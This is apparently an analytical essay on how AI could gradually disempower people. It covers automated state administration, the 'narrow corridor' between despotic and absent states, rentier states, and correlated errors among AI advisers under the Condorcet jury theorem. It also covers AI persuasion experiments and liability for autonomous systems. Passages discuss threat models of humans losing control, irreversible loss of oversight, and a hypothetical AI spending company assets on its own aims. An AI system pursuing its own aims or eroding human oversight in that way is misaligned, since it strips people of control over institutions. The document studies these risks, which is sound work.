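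Next, the country automates its administration. An official who thinks an instruction is illegal can refuse it, delay it or tell a newspaper, and a minister who needs ten thousand officials must expect some of them to do so. If a single AI system handles all the cases, the minister needs only the few people who maintain it, so refusal by officials becomes a weaker check. An engineer could build an AI system that refuses unlawful instructions, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened official, but that safeguard would depend on whoever can change the system.

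A government that wants to put down a protest needs soldiers and police to obey, and some may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance reduce the number who must agree, so people lose the protection that possible mutiny gave them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems may decline so subtly that no one notices until people have ceded their authority.

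Elections can stay honest and competitive even as the pressure on losers to accept the results weakens. A defeated government leaves office partly because it believes in the rules and partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would stop cooperating if it stayed. Once it no longer needs their cooperation, only its belief in the rules and any safeguards its predecessors built into the AI systems can make it leave. A newly elected government also inherits an administration that few people still understand well enough to redirect.

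By the end, the country has more capacity to act than ever, and its decisions may well be more coherent, since one system applies the same policy to every case. But people have less control over the country's aims. The steps could also happen in a different order. For example, a real government might automate its offices long before wages fell.

### A state too strong or too weak

People can lose control of their future by losing control of a powerful state, or by being left with a state too weak to carry out anything they decide. Bullock, Hammond and Krier treat these dangers together, using a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this framework, free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The corridor lies between two kinds of Leviathan, the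 philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. The despotic Leviathan suppresses its society, and the absent Leviathan cannot provide even basic services.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) draws the framework as a map, with the power of civil society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical. A language model lists the main events and trends of each period in a country's history, then scores both powers from 0 to 10. For the United Kingdom in 1829–1838, the trends it listed as strengthening society included the growth of manufacturing towns such as Manchester and Leeds, and of newspapers and political unions. These scores are weak evidence for the theory, because the model's answer mentioned Acemoglu and Robinson's own classification of the period, so the scores may not be independent of it. The example still helps place Kulveit and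 colleagues' argument on the map, since if concentrated industrial workforces strengthened civil society in Britain, replacing workers would weaken it.

According to Bullock and colleagues, the corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to extend their power, and new technology can shift the balance between them. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

Despotism becomes more likely as monitoring gets cheaper. A government can regulate only what it can observe, and until now someone had to watch the camera footage or read the files. If AI analyses everything as it happens, officials can punish every minor offence, even though many laws rely on lenient enforcement. In 2022 the United States road safety regulator had Tesla recall a version of its driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers regularly do the same and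 are rarely punished.

Governments are more likely to lose the ability to enforce their rules if AI spreads faster among companies, citizens and criminals than among officials. Private users could build financial structures too complex for a tax office to follow, or invent false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also generate more activity than regulators could track.

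Bullock and colleagues expect change to come through three channels:

- **Decisions within agencies.** A policy analyst's work might pass to a group of AI agents, one reading the licensing rules, another the case law and a third contacting outside parties, while a human administrator approves or rejects their recommendation. This could make decisions faster and more consistent. But nobody can punish an AI system as one punishes an official, and a fault in a model that many agencies share would cause the same mistake in all of them.
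- **The structure of agencies.** Benefits offices and police forces have traditionally relied on staff who meet the public and use their judgment. Automation favours what public administration scholars call system-level bureaucracies, in which a central system makes routine decisions and few such staff remain. Bullock and colleagues warn that unless someone deliberately designs ways for others to contribute, control will pass to very few people.
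- **Democratic input.** Citizens might let a personal AI model, or "digital twin", vote for them on questions they have no time to study. The twin may misjudge them or someone may manipulate it, and they may lose something by not taking part themselves.

Their analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how likely either failure is. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top 10% of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks.

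The two failures can also occur together. A government could watch every citizen closely and still be unable to tax a company that AI runs from abroad. This complicates any remedy, because strict limits on the government's use of AI would protect citizens from surveillance but make the company harder to police.

### How much work institutions have handed over

The public evidence on delegation is patchy. Bullock and colleagues cite an inventory that the United States government began in 2023, which listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in over 38 federal departments and independent agencies. The uses include forecasting crop yields, translating documents, sorting public comments and detecting fraud. Most produce or simplify data, or support decisions that officials make. Bullock and colleagues found no AI agents doing varied and complex tasks on their own.

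That inventory is now old, and a count of uses is a poor measure of influence. A chatbot that gives out office hours counts as much as a system that selects people for investigation. One such system, the American tax authority's Automated Correspondence Exam, automatically opens and processes audits of people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. It is simple rule-based software, and the agency uses it on these claims because they are simple enough for fixed rules. Bullock and colleagues hold it partly responsible for the high audit rate among claimants, which falls heavily on Black single mothers. A simple program can therefore have more power over people than a very capable one.

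A field evaluation they also cite illustrates the second possibility. A government introduced a model to detect fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the results. A model that does part of officials' work well is not enough to replace them.

People could also lose influence without AI fully taking over any job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people lose power in their everyday use of AI assistants, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams worked faster than people-only teams, they could win most of the work even if their results fit human values less well. Employment figures might hardly change, because every team would still have human members. The paper does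 not treat relying on an assistant as a problem in itself, and it describes gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural loss than the loss of power individuals experience when they use assistants.

Replacement may also be less gradual than the name suggests. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy whose firms can employ people, machines or both. Under certain technical assumptions, firms that combine the two reduce their human share smoothly as AI improves. If every firm is either human-only or machine-only, the shift can be sudden. Suppose that human-only firms make a product for 10, while machine-only firms' costs fall from 12 to 11 and then to 9. The human-only firms keep the whole market until the last step and then lose all of it. Long contracts and loyal customers would slow this change in real markets. Even so, a statistician who saw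 full human employment up to that point would have no reason to expect the collapse.

### Ownership and votes without labour

One objection to the six claims is that people would still own things and vote. If AI makes the economy three times as large, citizens could live on dividends or on taxes from AI companies. Pensioners already show that a group can do very well from the state without working. They vote in large numbers, and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions.

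Pensioners are a good example, but they live in a state that still needs other people, and most of its officials, soldiers and taxpayers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. We can't infer from their case how pensioners would fare if the government needed no human officials, soldiers or taxpayers.

Ownership also gives people less power than labour does. Workers can stop production by striking, but if shareholders who are angry with the government sell their shares, the machines keep working for the new owners. Owners' claims also hold only as long as courts and police enforce them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) faces this difficulty when it proposes corporations that AI systems would run and people would own. It considers the objection that these corporations would hasten human disempowerment, and answers partly that human owners would not willingly let an AI system spend the company's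 assets on its own aims. It concludes that the safeguards against other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. That is reasonable, but it means that ownership depends on control of the state and cannot replace it.

Shares are also unevenly distributed, so people as a whole could keep their property while most individuals had hardly any. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post presenting Kulveit and colleagues' argument, found the concentration of power among a few people a more robust prediction than the disempowerment of everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, contains a guess that disempowerment of this kind is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If a few hundred owners directed the AI systems that ran everything, some people would still be setting the aims, but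 humanity would be no closer to being a collective subject, because nearly everyone would have lost their part in it.

The objection refutes any claim that people will inevitably become poor. We don't know whether voting can protect them without the leverage their labour gives them, because voting has always had that leverage behind it.

### Trustworthy advisers and resistance

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad, even though human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It argues that if AI systems are aligned with people, handing decisions over could increase people's effective control, and refusing to do so could be a serious mistake. The essay also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge, since a slow loss of influence would leave time to react,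 whereas an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late to stop.

A participant in an online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI system is, roughly, one that lets people correct it and helps them do so.

Good AI advisers would help. A citizen who asked one whether a new law weakened the courts could get a careful answer in seconds. But ministries and companies would have advisers too, and probably better ones. Millions of people may also get the same mistaken advice from the same few models. Even when people recognize a danger, they may not have the means to stop it. Workers who know they are losing their bargaining power may still have nothing to bargain with. Making AI systems corrigible, or open to correction, has a similar limit because it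 does not settle whose corrections count. An AI system in a tax office may be fully corrigible by the finance minister but not by taxpayers.

Jedlička (2026) makes a more sociological version of the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it determined what society does. In their scenario, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He finds this implausible because people have often organised against changes they disliked. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

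Jedlička argues that people may react to the prospect of AI replacing them before it does, because they respond to what they think is happening. For example, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

The best reply to Jedlička is that past movements won concessions because workers went on strike and soldiers refused to fire, and AI would weaken both forms of pressure. But this reply works only if resistance comes late. If people mobilise while employers and armies still need them, as Jedlička thinks they may, they can use that pressure to obtain laws that last. In his view, the outcome therefore depends on whether people protest before they are replaced, and he does not claim to know whether they will. He expects conflict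 to make the future branch, reverse or change abruptly, and some of the outcomes could be worse than a slow decline.

### Rentier states

Some states already depend little on their citizens' work because they live mainly on income from natural resources. Political scientists call them rentier states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings. It argues that such governments earn most of their money from oil and so have little incentive to look after their people, most of whom live in abject poverty. A state that taxed AI instead of workers would be in the same position. The paper therefore urges governments to pass a tax on AI usage now, before they lose their incentive to share the proceeds.

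The claim about poverty is doubtful for two of the three countries, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which provide their citizens with free schools and public health care. A government that doesn't need its people's labour can still provide for them, perhaps to avoid unrest or because its rulers feel an obligation.

The same two countries also show that people can live comfortably and still have little say in what the state pursues. Both are monarchies whose citizens cannot vote the government out. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about influence, so the generosity of some rentier states does not refute it. Norway is a more encouraging case. It has large oil revenues and a secure democracy, but it already had a parliament, competing parties and an income tax when it struck oil in 1969, and it still taxes wages heavily. If Norway is any guide, institutions that exist before a windfall are more likely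 to survive it.

Rentier states are also only a partial precedent, because they still need people for almost everything except tax revenue. In 1978 striking oil workers stopped most of the exports that paid for the Shah of Iran's government, and in February 1979 his army declared itself neutral. A government with automated oil fields and automated security forces would not have faced either problem.

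Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, considers a future in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, and compares it to the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He presents this as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Colonisers arrived with their own aims and institutions, whereas the governments in Kulveit and colleagues' account start out answerable to the people they later stop needing. This gives people more opportunity to prepare than colonised societies had.

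### From lost influence to permanent loss

The weakest part of the argument is the last claim, that the loss would become irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to permanent disempowerment into stages. People first transfer important authority to AI, then their ability to direct events erodes, and then they lose every realistic means of restoring it. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. People who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

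Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the race between AI and oversight. They define a gap *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), where the first term is what AI systems can do at time *t* and the second is society's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens if the first term grows faster, but it may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and even a constant gap may already be dangerous. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, so the formula only helps to organise the question.

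Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence to be irreversible mainly because losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. How much influence people lose depends on the strength of this effect. Suppose that people start with 100 points of influence and lose 10, and that every loss causes a further loss *k* times as large. The total loss is 10 + 10*k* + 10*k*² + …, which equals 10/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than 1. People would lose 20 points if *k* were 0.5, and all 100 if it were 0.9. Resistance of the kind Jedlička describes would lower *k*, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the total loss to 25. No one has estimated *k* for any real society, and it would probably change as people lost influence.

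A loss of any size in this calculation, even a total one, may be temporary or permanent, depending on whether people can recover what they have lost. The commenter who thought concentrated power more likely than complete disempowerment listed three properties of the present world that protect people, and agreed that the same feedback would make them hard to regain once lost. Kulveit and colleagues also treat the question as open. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that their research priorities include finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and learning to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. The same paper notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, even within military affairs, and suggests that researchers might eventually detect it by following institutions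 over many years.

Such a study could look for ordinary things. Suppose voters in the hypothetical democracy elect a government that promises to put people back in charge of the tax office. The government would need staff who can still assess a return, records they can read without the AI system, and a contract that lets it change supplier. It would also need police who would enforce a court order against anyone who refused to hand over the passwords. The country could lose any of these through a budget cut or an unfilled vacancy, long before anyone tried to use them.

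## Collective judgment when members rely on AI advice

People can lose influence over an institution while keeping their jobs and votes in it. If members of a parliament or board take their judgments from AI systems, they still cast every vote, but the result may depend more on those systems than on the members' own reasoning.

### One adviser for 101 voters

Part of the case for letting many people vote comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) sets out the theorem's assumptions: there is an odd number of voters, all are equally likely to be right, each is right more often than not, and they judge independently, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being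 right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

Suppose that 101 voters are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>101−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.98,

where *k* runs from 51 to 101 and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 101. About 40 voters err on a typical question, and independent mistakes rarely pile up to 51.

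Now suppose that all 101 voters consult the same AI adviser, which is right 90% of the time, and adopt its answer. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But the voters are now all right or all wrong together, so the majority errs on 10 questions in 100, up from about 2.

Most people would follow an adviser only sometimes. The usual way to model this, which Karge describes, is an "opinion leader" whom each voter follows with a fixed probability, relying on their own judgment otherwise. For the 101 voters and their adviser, the model gives these results:

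| How often voters follow the adviser | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 98% |
| On 10% of questions | 63% | 98% |
| On 20% of questions | 66% | 93% |
| On 50% of questions | 75% | 90% |
| Always | 90% | 90% |

A little deference does almost no harm, but if voters follow the adviser half the time, the majority is already wrong as often as the adviser. A theorem that Karge restates implies that a very large group of such voters is still almost certain to be right if each follows the adviser on fewer than one question in six. Above that rate, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right whenever the adviser is wrong.

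These results depend heavily on the size of the group and on how accurate its members and the adviser are. An adviser that was right 99% of the time would beat the 101 independent voters. A three-member board whose members are each right 60% of the time reaches the right majority decision in only 65% of cases, so it would gain a great deal from an adviser that is right 90% of the time. Large bodies whose members make different mistakes could lose the most accuracy by relying on one adviser.

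Mistakes are also harder to correct when everyone has copied the adviser, because no one then holds the right answer. When the majority of the independent voters is wrong, usually more than 40 people still hold the right answer and can press for a second vote.

On the other hand, a shared adviser makes a group more coherent. The discursive dilemma cannot arise if all members copy one consistent set of answers, because the majority then agrees with the adviser on every question. The group is then as coherent as a body in which one person decides, even though every member has an equal vote.

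### Several advisers

Consulting several advisers helps if they make different mistakes. If the 101 voters divide evenly among three independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two advisers are, so it is right 97.2% of the time. With five advisers, this rises to 99.1%. Estlund warns in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that we cannot easily tell from the presence of opinion leaders whether votes are independent.

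But suppose that the advisers give the same answer on half of all questions, perhaps because they learned from the same material, and answer independently on the other half. The majority of three advisers is then right 93.6% of the time, and adding more advisers can never raise this above 95%, because on half of the questions they are in effect a single adviser. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that, in its model, adding more AI models never brings the majority's error to zero as long as the errors are correlated.

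### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent studies, compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, one with 349 language models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

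Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because some wrong answers tempt everyone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. Even with this adjustment, pairs of models failed together more often than chance would predict across 38 models and ten families of tests. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed in meaning were no less likely to fail together on the tests. So a committee can't assume that two systems will make different mistakes just because they seem to have different opinions.

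For a voting body, it is more useful to know how many independent voters a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of votes:

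*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, while Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, so adding the other eight improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

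Kohli found nearly the same figure, 1.99 effective votes, on a task in which the models chose the better of two responses and the right choice was fixed in advance. Mistakes are easier to identify on this task, because a model that disagrees with most people about an ambiguous sentence is not necessarily wrong. Models newer than those in the panel are more accurate, but judging by Kim and colleagues' results, they may well be more alike too.

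*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example closer to the work of institutions. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they outvoted the ones that were right.

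*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models sorting software packages were worth 1.6 independent evaluations. This figure does not measure shared error, because it is based on agreement across all of the models' answers, including the correct ones. Five perfect models would always agree, so they would score as a single evaluation.

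Users cannot easily detect the problem. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one. They also calculate that 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, would split with at least two on each side in about 61% of cases, although their majority would almost never be wrong. A user who found such splits confusing and preferred advisers that always agreed might well end up with a worse panel.

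Shared judgments can also produce an outcome that no institution intended. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were necessarily errors. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would have had much less chance of being considered fairly by other firms.

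### Questions without a right answer

The jury theorem does not apply when a group is choosing its aims or looking for ideas, because there is no correct answer for the majority to find. The danger in these cases is that members may all receive the same few suggestions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and found that the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%.

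Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this evidence does not establish the claim. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which would have little in common anyway. They also collected no human answers, so their data cannot show whether people's answers would have been more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues show that different instructions make the models' answers more diverse. Yet when they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

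Evidence about metaphors may not apply to public policy. A member who asks an AI system for unusual options may also get them, but few people do this by default. If every member of a committee asks an AI system what could be done about a housing shortage and gets much the same list, the committee will probably choose from that list, because it can't vote for an option that nobody proposes.

### Who frames the question

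On the three-member company board, a majority thinks the new AI system is dangerous and a majority thinks a pause would help, but a majority also opposes pausing. The board therefore pauses if it votes on the first two questions separately and acts on the answers, but continues if it votes directly on whether to pause.

Suppose that the board lets an AI system prepare its agenda. To save time, the agenda puts two of the three questions to a vote and derives the answer to the third from the members' rule that the company should pause if and only if both premises are true. There are three ways to do this:

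| Questions put to the vote | Majority answers | What the board then has to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system dangerous? Would a pause help? | Yes, yes | The company should pause |
| Is the system dangerous? Should we pause? | Yes, no | A pause would not help |
| Would a pause help? Should we pause? | Yes, no | The system is not dangerous |

The company carries on under both the second and third agendas, but it ends up with different beliefs. A board that has concluded its system is harmless may cut the safety budget the following month, whereas one that thinks the system is dangerous but that a pause would be useless would look for another remedy.

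A summary can have the same effect without a vote. One accurate summary of the board's discussion is "Most members think the system is dangerous, and most think a pause would help," although only A holds both views. Another is "Most members oppose a pause." A chair who reads only the first will probably announce a pause, and a chair who reads only the second will move on to the next item. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, and a fact-checker would find no false statements in either summary.

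This can happen without anyone intending it. A system trained to write short summaries might report only the members' views on the pause and leave out their reasons. If thousands of boards bought the same product, its way of summarizing would in effect become their procedure. A board can protect itself by deciding in advance which votes count, as List and Pettit's premise-based procedure does, but only if its members notice the problem.

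### How well AI persuades

An AI system can also change members' minds before they vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had.

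The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

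The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

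Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

The experiments measured individual opinions rather than group decisions. Each participant talked to one stranger, with no colleague to consult and no opponent to answer the arguments. Members of a parliament have parties, voters and public records that discourage them from changing sides. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, whereas a ministry would normally want its adviser to inform. These differences suggest that the effects would be smaller inside institutions. The effect also faded over time, but this is less reassuring, because a body that votes the same afternoon acts on the full effect, and the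 vote can bind it long after its members' opinions have drifted back.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides in a dispute use the best AI systems, the developers gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

### Newspapers, parties and expert staff

Members of institutions have always relied on shared sources of information and advice, so their judgments have never been independent. Newspapers give millions of readers the same facts and the same mistakes, parties tell legislators how to vote, and civil servants draft the options that ministers choose from. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, economic advisers who had never met relied on the same theories and the same reassuring bank balance sheets. AI advice should therefore be compared with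 the sources it replaces, and a more accurate source can improve decisions even if everyone uses it.

This reply is right about the starting point, so the fall from 98% to 90% exaggerates what a real parliament would lose. Little evidence compares the two in practice. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, and sorting sentences is unlike politics, where ten legislators from one party might be equivalent to barely more than one independent vote.

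AI advice could still reduce the differences between rival groups. A conservative and a socialist newspaper make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a parliament that has readers of both. If legislators on both sides consult the same model, or models with the same errors, their mistakes no longer cancel out. The same applies to a regulator and the company it regulates. An AI adviser can also address more questions than a party line does, since a legislator can ask it about every clause of every bill.

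AI persuasion is also harder to answer in public. Anyone can read a newspaper article and reply to it, but an AI system can give each member a different argument in a private conversation that opponents never see. Lobbyists and canvassers do this too, but somebody has to pay each one, which limits how many people they can reach.

A single AI system can do jobs that institutions have usually divided among several people, and this is the closest thing to a difference in kind. In a ministry, one official may advise the minister, another draft the question and a third write the minutes, and each may notice the others' mistakes. If one AI system does all three jobs, the same fault can affect every stage. Institutions have no technical need to arrange their work this way, though it may well be the cheapest option. On the board, the system that advised A, B and C about the danger would then also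 choose which two questions they voted on and write the minutes in which they might have looked for the error.

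## Organisations that have AI systems as members

If an AI system briefs a board, drafts its agenda and writes its minutes, the board is already a mixed organisation, in which both people and AI systems help it form judgments and act. AI systems might next take over the members' jobs. The board could remain a group agent throughout, with coherent judgments and the means to carry them out, but it would become harder to tell whose aims it pursued and who should answer for its mistakes.

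### Corporations and AI systems as agents

In his 2021 paper, List compares corporations with AI systems because both pursue goals and affect society without being human. He suggests that a group agent is a special kind of AI that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. In a court, for example, rules combine the judges' votes into a verdict.

Philosophers and lawyers have long studied corporate wrongdoing, so comparing AI systems to corporations gives them a starting point. List takes an example from Pettit. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility to a degree that matched the harm. This left a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly hold any person or body to account. List thinks treating the company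 itself as responsible might have closed the gap, through penalties on its assets or its permission to operate.

An AI system can leave a similar gap. A diagnostic system might miss a tumour even though its developer, the hospital and the regulator all took proper care. A doctor who made the same mistake might be to blame, but in this case no doctor made it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines cannot predict what their machines will do and so cannot be responsible for it. But List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them, though he thinks that everyone's share of responsibility, added together, may be less than a human culprit would have borne. He compares designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

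List acknowledges that the comparison between corporations and AI systems fails in one important way. A group agent cannot act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may need nobody once it is running. People make up a corporation, but they are only some of the causes of an AI system. Every corporation until now has therefore contained people who could object to what it was doing.

### Two conditions for high-stakes use

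List holds people responsible for what a corporation or an AI system does only if they played one of three roles. They may have enacted the decision knowingly and without coercion, as a manager or operator might. They may have authorised it, as owners, directors and regulators do. Or they may have designed the organisation or the system.

These people may not be responsible for the whole harm, so List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility itself or its legal representatives take full responsibility for what it does.

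To be fit to be held responsible, a system must be a moral agent, meaning that it can judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgment. It must also have the information it needs to judge its options, and control over which one it takes. List argues that wanting someone to blame is not enough to make a system responsible. A hurricane is not responsible for the enormous damage it can do, even when nobody else is.

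Engineers could try to build a moral agent by programming rules into it or by training it on many examples of good decisions. A system that follows programmed rules is easier to check in advance, but philosophers have never managed to write down a complete set of moral rules. Training may capture human judgment better, but the result is harder to verify. As a fallback, List proposes strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm their system does, even if they were not at fault. He wants to stop companies from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it".

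*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, rejects both conditions. It argues that moral AI may be technically infeasible and that patients should not have to wait for it. A system that diagnoses illness more accurately than doctors saves lives even if it cannot reason about right and wrong, and regulators can monitor it and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The comment also argues that strict liability is unfair, because someone who is assumed not to be fully responsible must still pay in full. A company director has at least agreed to take on legal responsibility, but nobody has an equivalent role for an AI system. If a company does agree to take responsibility for one, that is ordinary corporate responsibility. The comment suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

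The first criticism is right about the technical difficulty. But only one of List's conditions has to be met, so a hospital could use the diagnostic system as long as someone accepted liability for it. The charge of unfairness is more serious, but it is weaker where the operator profits from the system and can buy insurance. Many countries already make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. According to the comment, though, the harm in such cases is much smaller than the harm from, say, a mistaken military strike.

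Neither strict liability nor insurance determines who controls an organisation's aims. An insurer can pay every victim of a badly run agency for decades while the agency is still run the same way.

### The claim that little is new

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that states and corporations are already artificial agents. People built them to make decisions and keep commitments that outlast any individual, and have lived with their power for centuries. On this view, AI adds new artificial agents to a world that such agents already dominate.

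In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, Sandberg draws on psychology to reach a similar position. He describes laws, markets and even queues as cognitive artefacts, which help people solve coordination problems too hard for any one mind. If a rulebook can extend human thinking, so can software, and institutions may simply gain more non-human parts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise cite the view that bureaucracies and markets are forms of "artificial" intelligence.

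Much of this is true. No single official understands everything a large tax office does, and the office has always relied on forms and filing systems to preserve some of its knowledge. The hypothetical copper company, whose founder fixed its aim permanently, also shows that people can lose control of an organisation even when no AI is involved.

But Sandberg adds that these artefacts have so far depended on people acting autonomously, and that AI could make this unnecessary for producing material welfare. He asks whether people can benefit from much better coordination and still keep a liveable place in society. People's position in institutions could therefore change completely even if the institutions remained the same kind of thing.

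### Replacing a ten-person agency

One test of this is a hypothetical agency of ten people that Parliament has set up to keep rented homes safe. Three commissioners decide its priorities by majority vote. The other seven are a records clerk, three inspectors, a lawyer, a complaints officer and a secretary who prepares the commissioners' meetings. AI systems replace them one at a time.

| Step | Job that passes to AI | Effect on people's control of the agency's aims |
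|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records clerk | Very little, as long as people can read and correct the files |
| 2–4 | Three inspectors | The commissioners depend on AI reports about the state of the homes |
| 5 | Lawyer | No specialist on the staff checks whether a new policy fits the statute |
| 6 | Complaints officer | Tenants and landlords bring their objections to an AI system |
| 7 | Secretary | An AI system chooses which questions reach the commissioners |
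| 8 | First commissioner | An AI system has the deciding vote whenever the other two disagree |
| 9 | Second commissioner | The last human commissioner can no longer win a vote without AI support |
| 10 | Third commissioner | Nobody inside the agency sets its priorities |

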